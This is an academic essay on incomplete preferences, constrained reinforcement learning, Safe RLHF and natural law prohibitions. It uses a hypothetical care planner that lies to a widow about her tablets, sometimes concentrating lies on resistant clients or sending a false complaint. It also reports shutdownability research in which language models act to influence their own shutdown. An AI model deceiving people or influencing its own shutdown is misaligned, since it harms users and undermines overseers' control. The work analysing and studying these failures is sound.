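Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to remove them. They model the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In their example, two friends share a pizza, and both like pepperoni more than mushroom. One vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. If each gives up one veto, they can reach pepperoni.

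The widow's planner could get stuck in the same way. Suppose its committee has two members, a doctor who gives health a weight of 0.6 and a friend who gives it 0.4. In 50 of the next 100 weeks, A is already booked and the only possible change is to B. In the other 50, B is already booked and the only possible change is to A+. The doctor vetoes every change from A to B, and the friend vetoes every change from B to A+.

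| Agreement | Resulting weeks | Doctor's average | Friend's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 of A, 50 of B | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 50 of B, 50 of A+ | 5.15 | 5.10 |

Both gain from giving up their vetoes, by the totals each of them uses. This works because equal numbers of weeks move into B and out of it. If 25 weeks started with A and 75 with B, the friend would lose too many weeks of B. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random contract, under which the friend would give up her veto with a probability of one-third. On average, 25 weeks would move into B and 25 out of it, so the only overall change would be from A to A+.

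Once both have given up their vetoes, the planner ranks all three options, with A+ first, B second and A last. If its utilities are weighted sums, only a health weight between 0.48 and 0.5 produces this order. Neither the doctor nor the friend thinks a weight in that range is right, but they accepted it because it got them more weeks of A+.

Planning over time is therefore a second way hidden commensuration can arise. In the earlier argument, the choice of a single efficient policy implied an exchange rate. Here the planner starts without a rate but has a reason to adopt one, because doing so could give better results over many weeks. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only complete preferences, or preferences that work like them, are stable.

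Petersen denies that gaps lead to worse results. The committee gets stuck because it refuses every exchange across a gap, but a gap also permits accepting one. Accepting both kinds of change is better at every permissible weight, so a planner that compares whole policies wouldn't need a contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related weakness in their model, whose members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract.

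Petersen has the better argument about whether preferences must become complete. The two planners would make the same bookings for those 100 weeks, but they would differ if the widow could later choose directly between A+ and B. The planner bound by a contract would book A+ without asking her, while the planner that only followed a policy for those weeks would still have a gap in its preferences and could ask.

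### A bonus in one of two boxes

Gaps also raise a problem when nobody knows which option is which. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) discusses a case that philosophers call opaque sweetening. In a home-care version, a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets A and which gets B. Someone then adds half a point of health to the left box without looking inside. On heads, the left box holds A+ and the right holds B. On tails, the left box holds B+, which scores 2.5 for health and 8 for company, and the right holds A.

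| Weight on health | Heads: left against right | Tails: left against right | Average: left against right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.60 against 5.60 | 5.80 against 4.40 | 5.20 against 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 against 5.00 | 5.25 against 5.00 | 5.25 against 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 5.90 against 4.40 | 4.70 against 5.60 | 5.30 against 5.00 |

The left box has the higher average at every permissible weight, because the bonus adds half a point of health whichever way the coin lands. But within each outcome, heads or tails, which box ranks higher depends on the weight, so there is a gap in the agent's preferences in both cases. Hare advises taking the box with the bonus.

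Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended the opposing view in 2014. The widow knows that if she looked inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, whatever she saw. She can therefore be sure that the right box is no worse than the left, and she may take it.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, agree with Hare. They hold that one gamble is better than another if it offers the same chances of better outcomes. By this principle the left box is better, because it offers equal chances of A+ and B+, while the right box offers equal chances of A and B.

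The dispute is about whether it matters how the contents of the two boxes are linked. Suppose the coin had put A in both boxes for heads and B in both for tails. The left box would then be better however the coin landed, and nobody would defend taking the right one. But each box, considered alone, offers the same chances as in Hare's case. Anyone who thinks it is permissible to take the right box in Hare's case must therefore believe that something besides each box's chances matters.

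Hare's advice seems right, especially for a planner that faces the choice often. Over 100 weeks, always taking the left box would give about 50 weeks of A+ and 50 of B+, instead of 50 of A and 50 of B. A new natural lawyer can accept this advice too, because it requires no exchange rate between health and company, only that A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B.

Another case is more awkward for anyone who represents gaps with a set of weights. Suppose a steady plan scores 4.5 for both health and company, and the planner's preferences have a gap between this plan and A, and another between it and B. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 at every weight, so the planner must prefer the toss to the steady plan, even though it prefers neither A nor B to that plan.

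*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, and takes this as a reason to give up independence.

In the widow's case, preferring the toss means letting the health she gains if the coin lands one way make up for the health she loses if it lands the other. Someone who cares about the week she actually gets can reject that. Unlike the preference for the bonus, the preference for the toss doesn't follow just from ranking versions of the same plan.

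### Training an agent to have gaps

The grid-world agents mentioned earlier, which showed no preference between longer and shorter games, come from research aimed at making AI systems that don't resist shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trained simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the training method to neural networks and language models.

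Their agents play games on a small grid, where they collect coins before time runs out and can press a button to get more time. In one game, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary reward would teach it to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues instead make the agent play a series of identical-looking games and reward each coin as follows:

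reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a game of the length it chose. Dividing by m makes the best short game and the best long game each worth 1. The other factor discourages repetition. In it, i is the number of the current game, k is the number of possible lengths, a counts the earlier games of the same length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the short game in the first two rounds, the best short game in the third round gives a reward of 0.9 and the best long game gives about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect all the coins it can.

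Cullen and colleagues trained two kinds of neural-network agent, using the standard algorithms PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, ranging from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths.

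| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The PPO agents scored 11% higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, and the A2C agents scored 18% higher. Their choices were still fairly uneven. An agent that picked one of two lengths 79% of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.74.

Choosing at random could also indicate indifference, but this reward is designed to produce a gap in preferences. If the coin in the long game were worth 5 instead of 4, m would also rise, so the best long game would still be worth 1. The agent would have no reason to choose the long game more often, whereas an indifferent agent would switch to the improved option.

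A later account of the same project reports tests of four language models in a new kind of situation, where they can give something up to influence when shutdown happens. The share of answers in which they did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained on a conventional reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points in a further test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain.

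*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this kind of neutrality can make an agent give up a great deal. A neutral agent keeps choosing at random between short and long games, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the long one. The widow's gap between A and B is different, because a large enough improvement would close it. If friends could visit during the week of treatment and raise its company score from 2 to 6, A would be better than B at every permissible weight. A planner trained to treat the two kinds of week as the agents treat long and short games would still book B half the time.

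## Is a constraint a price under another name?

An engineer who doesn't want to weigh two goods against each other can maximize one and limit the other. Unlike with a weighted sum, nobody has to say how much of one good makes up for a loss of the other, so this design seems to respect incommensurable goods more. But the standard way to train an agent to stay within a limit is to multiply the limited quantity by a number and subtract the result from the reward, which is exactly how an engineer would write a price.

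### A budget for lies

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds one or more costs to the ordinary process, with a budget for each. A cost can be anything the designer wants to limit, such as energy use or collisions. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard statement of the problem, which with one cost is:

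maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_c(π) is the corresponding expected sum of its costs, and d is the budget. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose the widow has chosen B, the week with friends, which scores 2 for health. She often skips her tablets, and the planner reminds her several times a day. It has learned that she takes them if it tells her, falsely, that her doctor will count them tonight. If the planner lies in a share p of its conversations with her, her health score rises by 5p, so always lying would raise it from 2 to 7. The care agency sets a budget that caps p at 0.02, or one conversation in fifty. A positive budget shows how the method works, though a natural law theorist would object to any budget above zero.

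Every lie improves her health, so the best feasible policy lies as often as the constraint allows. The planner lies in 2% of conversations, chosen at random, and her health score is 2.1.

### From a limit to a multiplier

Ordinary learning algorithms maximize a reward and have no place for a limit. Engineers therefore usually move the cost into the reward, using a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative:

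L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve, with λ subtracted from the agent's score for each unit of cost. In the widow's case, the penalized score is 2 + 5p − λ(p − 0.02).

| Multiplier | Never lies | Lies 2% of the time | Always lies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 3.08 | Always lies |
| 5 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | All tie |
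| 6 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.12 | Never lies |

Each lie adds 5 to the planner's score, and the penalty subtracts λ. If λ is below 5, the planner should always lie. If it is above 5, the planner should never lie, and at exactly 5 every rate of lying scores the same. So no value of λ makes lying 2% of the time the single best policy.

At a multiplier of 5, the best penalized score is 2.10, the same as her health score under the constrained policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem that explains the match. At the right multiplier, the best penalized score in a CMDP always equals the best score that the budget allows. However, maximizing the penalized score at that multiplier may not give the right policy, because of the tie between policies.

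Engineers rarely know the right multiplier in advance, so they adjust it during training. After each round, the program applies this rule, where α is a step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

The multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent stays under it. Suppose each round lasts a week, λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the planner always follows the best policy for the current multiplier. The planner lies in every conversation for the first six weeks, while the multiplier rises by 0.98 a week to 5.88. It then stops lying, and the multiplier falls by 0.02 a week. Once the multiplier drops below 5, the planner lies for another whole week.

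From then on, the planner alternates between one week of lying and 49 weeks of honesty. In the long run it lies in 2% of conversations, exactly as the budget allows, but it doesn't follow the constrained policy in any single week. If the engineer stopped the updates at any point, the planner would lie either always or never.

### What the multiplier measures

Kushwaha and colleagues call the multiplier the "price" of violating a constraint. More exactly, it is a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the budget loosens. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.03 would add 0.05 to her health score, a rate of 5 points per unit of p.

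The multiplier of 5 comes from the effect of lies on her tablet-taking, and nobody's opinion of honesty went into it. It would still be 5 if the agency allowed lies in 90% of conversations, so a strict agency and a lenient one would get the same price.

A budget and a price also respond differently when the facts change. Suppose her doctor switches her to better tablets, so that lying adds 10p to her health instead of 5p. A planner with a fixed price of 6 per lie never lied before and now lies every time. A planner with a budget still lies in 2% of conversations, and its multiplier rises to 10. A constraint therefore differs from a price in what it holds fixed, which is the amount of lying rather than the rate of exchange between honesty and health.

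### Why a fixed price can fail

The tie at 5 has a general cause, which Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A constrained problem may not, because each deterministic policy either breaks the limit or leaves some of the budget unused. At the right multiplier, one of these deterministic policies must then tie with the constrained policy.

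Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins equally often whatever she does. But unless she also plays each move equally often, Bob can change his strategy and beat her. Similarly, at a multiplier of 5 the planner does equally well at any rate of lying, but the training loop leaves the multiplier unchanged only if that rate is 2%.

The best constrained policy may also depend on where the agent might have started. Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and two rewards. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least 0. An agent on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the main reward and loses 1 of the second. An agent on the right stays there and earns 1 of each.

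| Chance of starting on the left | How often an agent on the left should move right |
|---|---|
| 100% | Never |
| 80% | A quarter of the time |
| 50% or less | Always |

In the middle row, the agent loses an average of 0.2 of the second reward by moving and gains 0.2 from the times it starts on the right. The best action for an agent on the left therefore depends on how often it would have started somewhere else, as well as on its current situation. In an ordinary process, by contrast, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting point.

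As Szepesvári acknowledges, randomizing can be hard to defend because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. If the widow asked why the planner lied to her on Tuesday but not on Monday, the only explanation would be that the random draw came out differently. But if randomization is forbidden, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The amount of randomness can at least be small, since with one constraint, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state.

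Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a more practical task whose solution no fixed price can produce. A robot watches two regions with a base between them. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one region or the other, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time at each of the three places.

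Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step in a region, with the amount set separately for each of the two regions. If both amounts are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If one amount is above 1 and higher than the other, it stays in that region forever. If both are 1, every policy earns the same.

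Their solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training ends. During training, the robot learns what to do at every value of the multipliers. Once it is at work, each multiplier tracks how far the robot has fallen behind in one region, so the multiplier for a neglected region rises until the robot goes there. The researchers prove that the robot meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, while earning close to the maximum possible main reward. In 100 simulated runs with four regions, the robot met all four requirements every time.

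The widow's planner used its multiplier in the same way. The multiplier fell a little with each honest week, and after 49 of them it was low enough for the planner to lie for a week. It is strange to treat a person this way, though the method is sensible for dividing a robot's patrols.

### The axioms that a limit breaks

A single reward always satisfies the axioms of independence and continuity, but a limit on an average can violate both. In the earlier example, mixing plans A and D each with B reversed their ranking, which violates independence. The budget for lies also violates it, because mixing in honest conversations can bring a planner that lies too often back within its limit.

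Continuity fails because, given three policies, there may be no gamble between the best and the worst that ranks equal to the middle one. Suppose the best policy is to lie in 2% of conversations, which uses the whole budget, the middle one is never to lie, and the worst is always to lie. A gamble with even a tiny chance of the worst policy goes over the budget, so it ranks below never lying. Without that chance, the gamble is just the best policy, which ranks above never lying. Bowling and colleagues' own example also relies on a feasible policy that uses its whole budget.

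Both failures fit Skalse and Abate's theorem that a single Markov reward can express only a weighted sum.

### Safe RLHF

In 2023, researchers at Peking University brought constraints of this kind into the training of language models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. When people give one overall verdict on each pair, each person must decide how much danger to accept for the sake of helpfulness.

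In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked annotators separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. The annotators also labeled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall verdict. The difference is modest, but it suggests that people find two goods easier to judge separately than together.

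The helpfulness verdicts trained a reward model. The harm verdicts and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score. Dai and colleagues first aimed to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant that makes the limit stricter or looser. Training then alternated between updating the language model and updating the multiplier.

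They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and from the second round added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On the test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The final model scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

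The researchers also trained models with a fixed weight on harm, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the moving multiplier.

### When a fixed price is enough

The ties described above don't explain those results, because RLHF penalizes the language model for drifting away from the model it started as (KL regularization). With this penalty, each multiplier has a single best policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the formula. With one reward and one cost, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability times exp((r − λc)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, c is its cost, λ is the multiplier,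 and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the planner originally lied in 10% of conversations, and β is 1. It still lies in 10% when the multiplier is 5, but in 4% at 6 and 2% at about 6.7. Fixing the price at that last value therefore produces exactly the behavior the budget allows.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a small set of sample prompts to find such a price, which they call "a shadow price for harmfulness". Without changing the language model, they have it write several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the price. For one version of Llama, an open model from Meta, the right λ was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit on average cost, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. A fixed weight might therefore have worked in the earlier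 experiment, even though the seven tried there failed.

Such a price is right only for the circumstances it was calculated for. If the better tablets made lies twice as useful, a planner that kept the price at 6.7 per lie would lie in 75% of conversations. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its price may also be wrong if the prompts people send differ from the sample.

Finding the right multiplier during training is also harder than proving that it exists. Li and colleagues point out that the usual updates are guaranteed to reach the solution only on average over many rounds, while developers release the model from the last round. The multiplier and the model can keep circling the solution. Their method predicts how both will change next and corrects each update accordingly. They prove that the last round then reaches the solution, or comes close to it when the policy is a neural network.

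Another approach uses a fixed penalty but charges it only on the amount over budget. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess as small as the designer likes. For the widow's planner, the score becomes:

2 + 5p − λ × max(p − 0.02, 0)

With any λ above 5, the best policy is to lie in exactly 2% of conversations. The planner gains 5 from each lie up to that limit, and the penalty for each lie beyond it is greater than 5. A λ of 6 and a λ of 600 produce the same behavior, which is set by the 2% limit, so neither number measures what a lie is worth to anyone. The engineer can't turn this into a penalty on each lie, because whether a lie is penalized depends on how often the planner lies overall.

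Human judges preferred the resulting language model to earlier ones in about 60% of comparisons. The limit still applies to average harm because, Pandit and colleagues argue, enforcing it on every answer would make training brittle.

### Paying for harm with good behavior

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this weakness "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is harmful.

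The agency's planner could do the same across its clients. Suppose it serves 1,000 people and talks to each of them equally often. Nine hundred take their tablets willingly, so the planner gains nothing by lying to them. It can use the whole budget on the other hundred, lying to them in 20% of conversations while its overall rate stays at 2%. If another thousand cooperative clients signed up, it could lie to the same hundred people in 40% of conversations under the same budget.

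This pattern follows from what the agent is trained to do. An agent that maximizes health within a limit on its average amount of lying will lie where lying improves health most, which means to the people who most resist taking their medicine. As in Szepesvári's example, how it treats one person depends on how many other people it might have been dealing with.

Peng and colleagues tested whether such offsetting happens in practice. They started with a language model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer. Their own method counts the cost of a safe answer as zero, so safe answers can't offset harmful ones, and it reduced the number of unsafe answers. It also did better than strong alternatives on Alpaca-7B and a version of Llama.

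This answers the objection about offsetting, but training still uses a price. In theory, the new method is equivalent to a limit on every answer, because the multiplier may grow without bound. During a training run, however, the multiplier is always finite. If it is 10, an answer with a cost of 0.1 is still worth giving when it gains more than one point of helpfulness.

### Stronger guarantees

A model trained with Safe RLHF may also seem to meet its limit in training and then exceed it in use. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) propose HC-RLHF to address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method trains the model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests it on held-out data. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost at a chosen confidence level. If the bound is over the limit, the program returns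 "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Such a test can fail the widow's planner even when its observed rate of lying is within the budget. If it lies in 15 of 1,000 test conversations, the observed rate is 1.5%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.1%, so it fails. If it lies in 150 of 10,000 conversations, the bound is about 1.7% and it passes. When the researchers applied their method to three small language models, it produced safe models with high probability and improved on earlier methods in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

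The guarantee still applies only to an average. A planner that passes has very probably kept its overall rate of lying below 2%, but it may have told all its lies to the same few people.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of harm with a method called RAD. For every level of harm, the new model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed that level, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. For example, if the cost model scores a white lie 1 and a serious lie 10, the new model should be no more likely than the reference to produce a response scoring above 1, even if it tells fewer white lies.

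| Planner | White lies | Serious lies | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3% of conversations | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| New | None | 0.4% | 0.04 |

A limit on average cost does not distinguish between these two planners. The dominance test rejects the new planner because that planner is four times as likely as the other to tell a serious lie.

Dominance depends only on how the harms are ranked, so the new planner would fail the test whether a serious lie was scored as 10 or 1,000. For anyone who doubts that harms have a common unit, this is an advantage over an average, which treats one serious lie as equal to ten white ones. In tests, RAD's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and about as helpful.

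Dominance doesn't protect each individual, though. A new model could tell the same number of lies of each kind as the reference model but tell them all to the widow. The reference model also sets the standard, so somebody has to decide that its level of harm is acceptable.

### Choosing the budget

All these methods look for the best policy within a given limit, so people must do the weighing left out of the reward when they set that limit. In Safe RLHF, annotators help set this limit by deciding which answers count as safe, and their labels fix the zero point of the cost scale. Engineers choose the training prompts and the constant that tightens or loosens the limit. Because the limit applies to an average over these prompts, adding thousands of harmless questions about cooking would leave more room for harmful answers to other questions.

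The cost model can also misjudge harm. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character might pick a lock. The answer was that this can't be done without a lockpick, and that one should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this answer as unsafe, apparently because of its keywords. An error like this uses up part of the budget on an answer that harms nobody.

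The agency's 2% may or may not rest on an exchange rate between health and honesty. Its managers might have looked at the multiplier and loosened the budget until they judged that another 0.05 points of health wasn't worth one more lie in every hundred conversations. In that case, they put a price on honesty and then wrote it down as a limit. But the figure might instead come from the widow, who told them she wouldn't mind being fooled about her tablets as long as it was rare. She need not have compared honesty with health on any scale. The planner would run the same code in both cases, and its multiplier would be 5.

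## Do learned constraints resemble natural law prohibitions?

A constrained planner sets aside the policies that break a limit and looks for the best of the rest. Natural law ethics has a similar two-part structure. Its prohibitions rule out certain acts, and people pursue the various goods within those limits. But the prohibitions are supposed to protect goods without weighing them, and it isn't obvious that a cost function and a budget can do the same.

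### Precepts that bind on every occasion

Aquinas explains the structure in *Whether fraternal correction is a matter of precept?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that people have a duty to correct a friend who does wrong, but not at every time and place. A person may wait for a better moment, or hold back if correction would only make the friend worse. Someone with spiritual charge of another person must seek him out to correct him, but people have no such duty toward their neighbors in general, because it would turn them into spies on one another.

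The duty is flexible because it comes from an affirmative precept, which calls for an act of virtue. Such an act is virtuous only if the person does it where, when and how she should. A negative precept forbids an act that is wrong in itself, so it binds "always and for all times."

Finnis (2015), in *Veritatis Splendor*, a paper on Pope John Paul II's 1993 encyclical of that name, adds an asymmetry he finds in Aquinas. An act is right only if its immediate purpose, further purpose and circumstances are all right, so a single defect makes it wrong. A person who notices that an option involves an act that is always wrong should therefore stop considering that option. Finnis had defended such prohibitions at length in *Moral Absolutes* (1991). He thinks that after the wrong options are excluded, several incompatible options usually remain and none of them is best.

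A constrained learner shares much of this structure. As the problem is stated, a high reward can't make up for breaking its limits. Anthropic makes a similar division for its AI model Claude, separating a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create biological weapons, from the many cases where Claude should weigh costs and benefits.

The standard constrained learner differs from natural law in how it treats the options that its constraints permit. It maximizes one reward, so if that reward is health, it books A+ every week and the widow has no choice. Using a single reward is only common practice, though. An engineer could apply the same constraints to a reward vector and compute the undominated honest policies, which would let her choose between A+ and B.

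Affirmative precepts also fit badly with a reward for each good deed. A planner that earned a point for every useful reminder would keep reminding the widow for as long as it earned points, much like the spies Aquinas had in mind. An engineer could do better here too by making the reward depend on whether the moment is suitable.

### A budget of zero

The care agency's budget let the planner lie in 2% of conversations, whereas a precept that binds on every occasion allows no lies. But a constrained decision process can also have a budget of zero. If each lie counts as 1 and each honest conversation as 0, the average can be 0 only if the planner never lies. The allowance therefore comes from the agency's choice of budget, not from the mathematics.

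A zero budget for lies rules them out of the final policy, but the learner still finds out during training how much reward each lie would bring. The usual training method raises a multiplier that penalizes lying until lies no longer increase the learner's net reward. A person who calculated every morning what she would gain by lying, and stayed honest because the penalty was too high, would not be following the norm as Finnis describes it.

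Grisez makes a related distinction in *Christian Moral Principles*. Someone who weighs consequences might call a norm against killing "virtually exceptionless" because the killing it forbids is hardly ever the lesser evil. Grisez instead wants a norm that holds whatever details are added to the case. Hartley (1992), reviewing *Moral Absolutes*, stresses that such a norm excludes all exceptions, including those nobody has yet imagined.

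A fixed penalty of 1,000 points for always lying would keep the planner honest with the widow, since her health score can rise by at most 8 points. An observer could not tell this penalty from a prohibition, but a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty, while a prohibition would hold regardless of the gain.

### What the planner does and what it causes

In the standard model, a cost depends on the state and the action. An engineer might assign a cost whenever the widow believes something false, or whenever the planner says something false. The norm against lying concerns a choice to deceive, which is different from both. In each of these cases, the widow wrongly comes to believe that her doctor will count her tablets tonight.

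| What the planner does | False sentence? | Deception as a means? |
|---|---|---|
| It tells her he will count them, though its calendar shows he won't | Yes | Yes |
| It tells her he is visiting, which is true, so that she stays in, and foresees that she will expect a count | No | No |
| It tells her he is visiting, which is true, so that she will expect a count | No | Yes |
| It tells her he will count them, because its calendar is out of date | Yes | No |

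A penalty for false beliefs treats all four cases alike, while a penalty for false sentences applies to the honest mistake in the last row but not to the trick in the third.

The second row depends on a distinction Aquinas draws in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*. One act may have two effects, and the effect the person intends determines what kind of act it is morally. A man who fights off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies. He must not use more force than he needs, and as a private person he must not intend the death. This passage gave rise to the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* summarizes as the idea that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that they may not cause intentionally.

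Side effects still matter. Aquinas holds in the next article that someone who kills by accident is guilty if he was careless, but not if he was doing something lawful and took due care. In the second row, the planner could prevent the misunderstanding with one more sentence, so leaving her to expect a count would be careless, though not a lie.

Some developers already distinguish between acts that have similar results. Businesses that use Claude give it written instructions, called a system prompt, and may ask it to keep them confidential. Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to reveal their contents, but not to deny that they exist.

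A cost function can easily separate the first and last rows if the state includes the planner's calendar. The second and third are harder to separate because the planner says the same words in the same state. They differ in whether the planner would still have said those words if she were not going to draw a false conclusion. The cost of one action in one state can't depend on that counterfactual, so the formalism, at least in its standard form, can't separate these two rows. This matters in practice because training reinforces whatever gets the tablets taken, so a planner penalized only for false sentences is likely to learn to say misleading true ones.

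People disagree about intentions too, which would make it hard to label examples for training. Hartley recalls a cartoon in which a man points a gun at a bank teller and says he is starting his own economic recovery program. Even Grisez and Finnis have disagreed about capital punishment. By Hartley's account, Grisez thinks the state intends the criminal's death as a means, while Finnis has treated it as a side effect of doing justice.

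Scholars also dispute what Aquinas meant. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it wrong to cause the deaths of innocent people, even when the deaths are foreseen but not intended. Peter Knauer read the passage on self-defense as support for proportionalism, the view that a good enough reason can justify causing any harm. Cavanaugh (1995) rejects that reading.

The planner may also have no intentions at all. Finnis explains that the encyclical's norms apply only to behavior that someone could freely choose. On that view, the norm against lying binds the people who build and run the planner. If the agency's managers set the budget at 2% because lies get people to take their tablets, they have chosen deception as a means. But suppose they tried to eliminate false statements, and the best available planner still makes them in 2% of conversations. Even if the planner behaves the same as in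 the first case, the managers have accepted those statements as a side effect, and we should ask whether they took enough care.

### Lying to prevent lies

A limit on the number of lies gives the planner a reason to choose lies with larger effects. Suppose it has fifty conversations a week with the widow, so that a 2% limit allows one lie a week. It could use that lie for one tablet reminder, or it could tell her on Monday that her tablet box contains a sensor that reports to the doctor. If the second lie works all week, it brings the full health benefit of fifty smaller ones and stays within the limit.

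Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes two ways of taking rights seriously. Under what Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights," the goal is to minimize the total number of violations, so an official might punish an innocent man to stop a mob from committing worse crimes. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do. The official may not punish the innocent man, even if the mob then violates more rights than the punishment would have.

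In the home-care version, a carer tells the widow several lies a day, and the planner can have the carer replaced by sending the agency one false complaint. If the planner's constraint counts every lie told by anyone involved in her care, sending the complaint lowers the total. If it counts only the planner's own lies and the limit is zero, the planner can't send the complaint. An engineer can therefore write something close to a side constraint by choosing carefully whose acts to count.

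Discounting can weaken a constraint on lying. If lies count 1% less with each successive conversation, a lie told 69 conversations from now counts about half as much as one told today. A planner with a positive budget for lies could then tell more of them by postponing them. This can't happen with a budget of zero, because a discounted lie still counts for more than zero.

Augustine faced an older version of the problem around 420, when some Christians wanted to expose secret heretics by lying to them. As Finnis recounts it, Augustine admired their zeal but thought they were doing evil so that good might come. He also rejected the broader claim that a person may lie to keep others from sinning. He accepted that people are in some respects responsible for more than their own acts, but he did not accept that a wrong act becomes right whenever it prevents a greater wrong.

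### Limits that nobody can meet

When there are several constraints, there may be no policy that satisfies them all. Suppose the agency requires an average of at least 6 for health and 6 for company. The two scores would have to total at least 12, but no plan or mix of plans totals more than 10.5. During training, the multipliers on both constraints would keep rising, and the planner would trade a shortfall in one good against a shortfall in the other.

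Prohibitions on acts don't conflict like this, because a person can obey all of them at once by refraining. The planner can always avoid lying by saying nothing. Most apparent moral dilemmas involve an affirmative duty, which can give way. Grisez gives the example of someone who promises to go sailing and wakes up with what seems to be appendicitis. She should break the promise, because no reasonable friend would want her to keep it.

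The agency's two minimums are affirmative demands written as constraints, which gives them the same mathematical form as a prohibition. An engineer can still distinguish demands from prohibitions by reserving hard limits for acts the planner can always avoid. A limit on outcomes, such as "she never believes anything false," would bring the problem back, since the planner doesn't control everything she hears.

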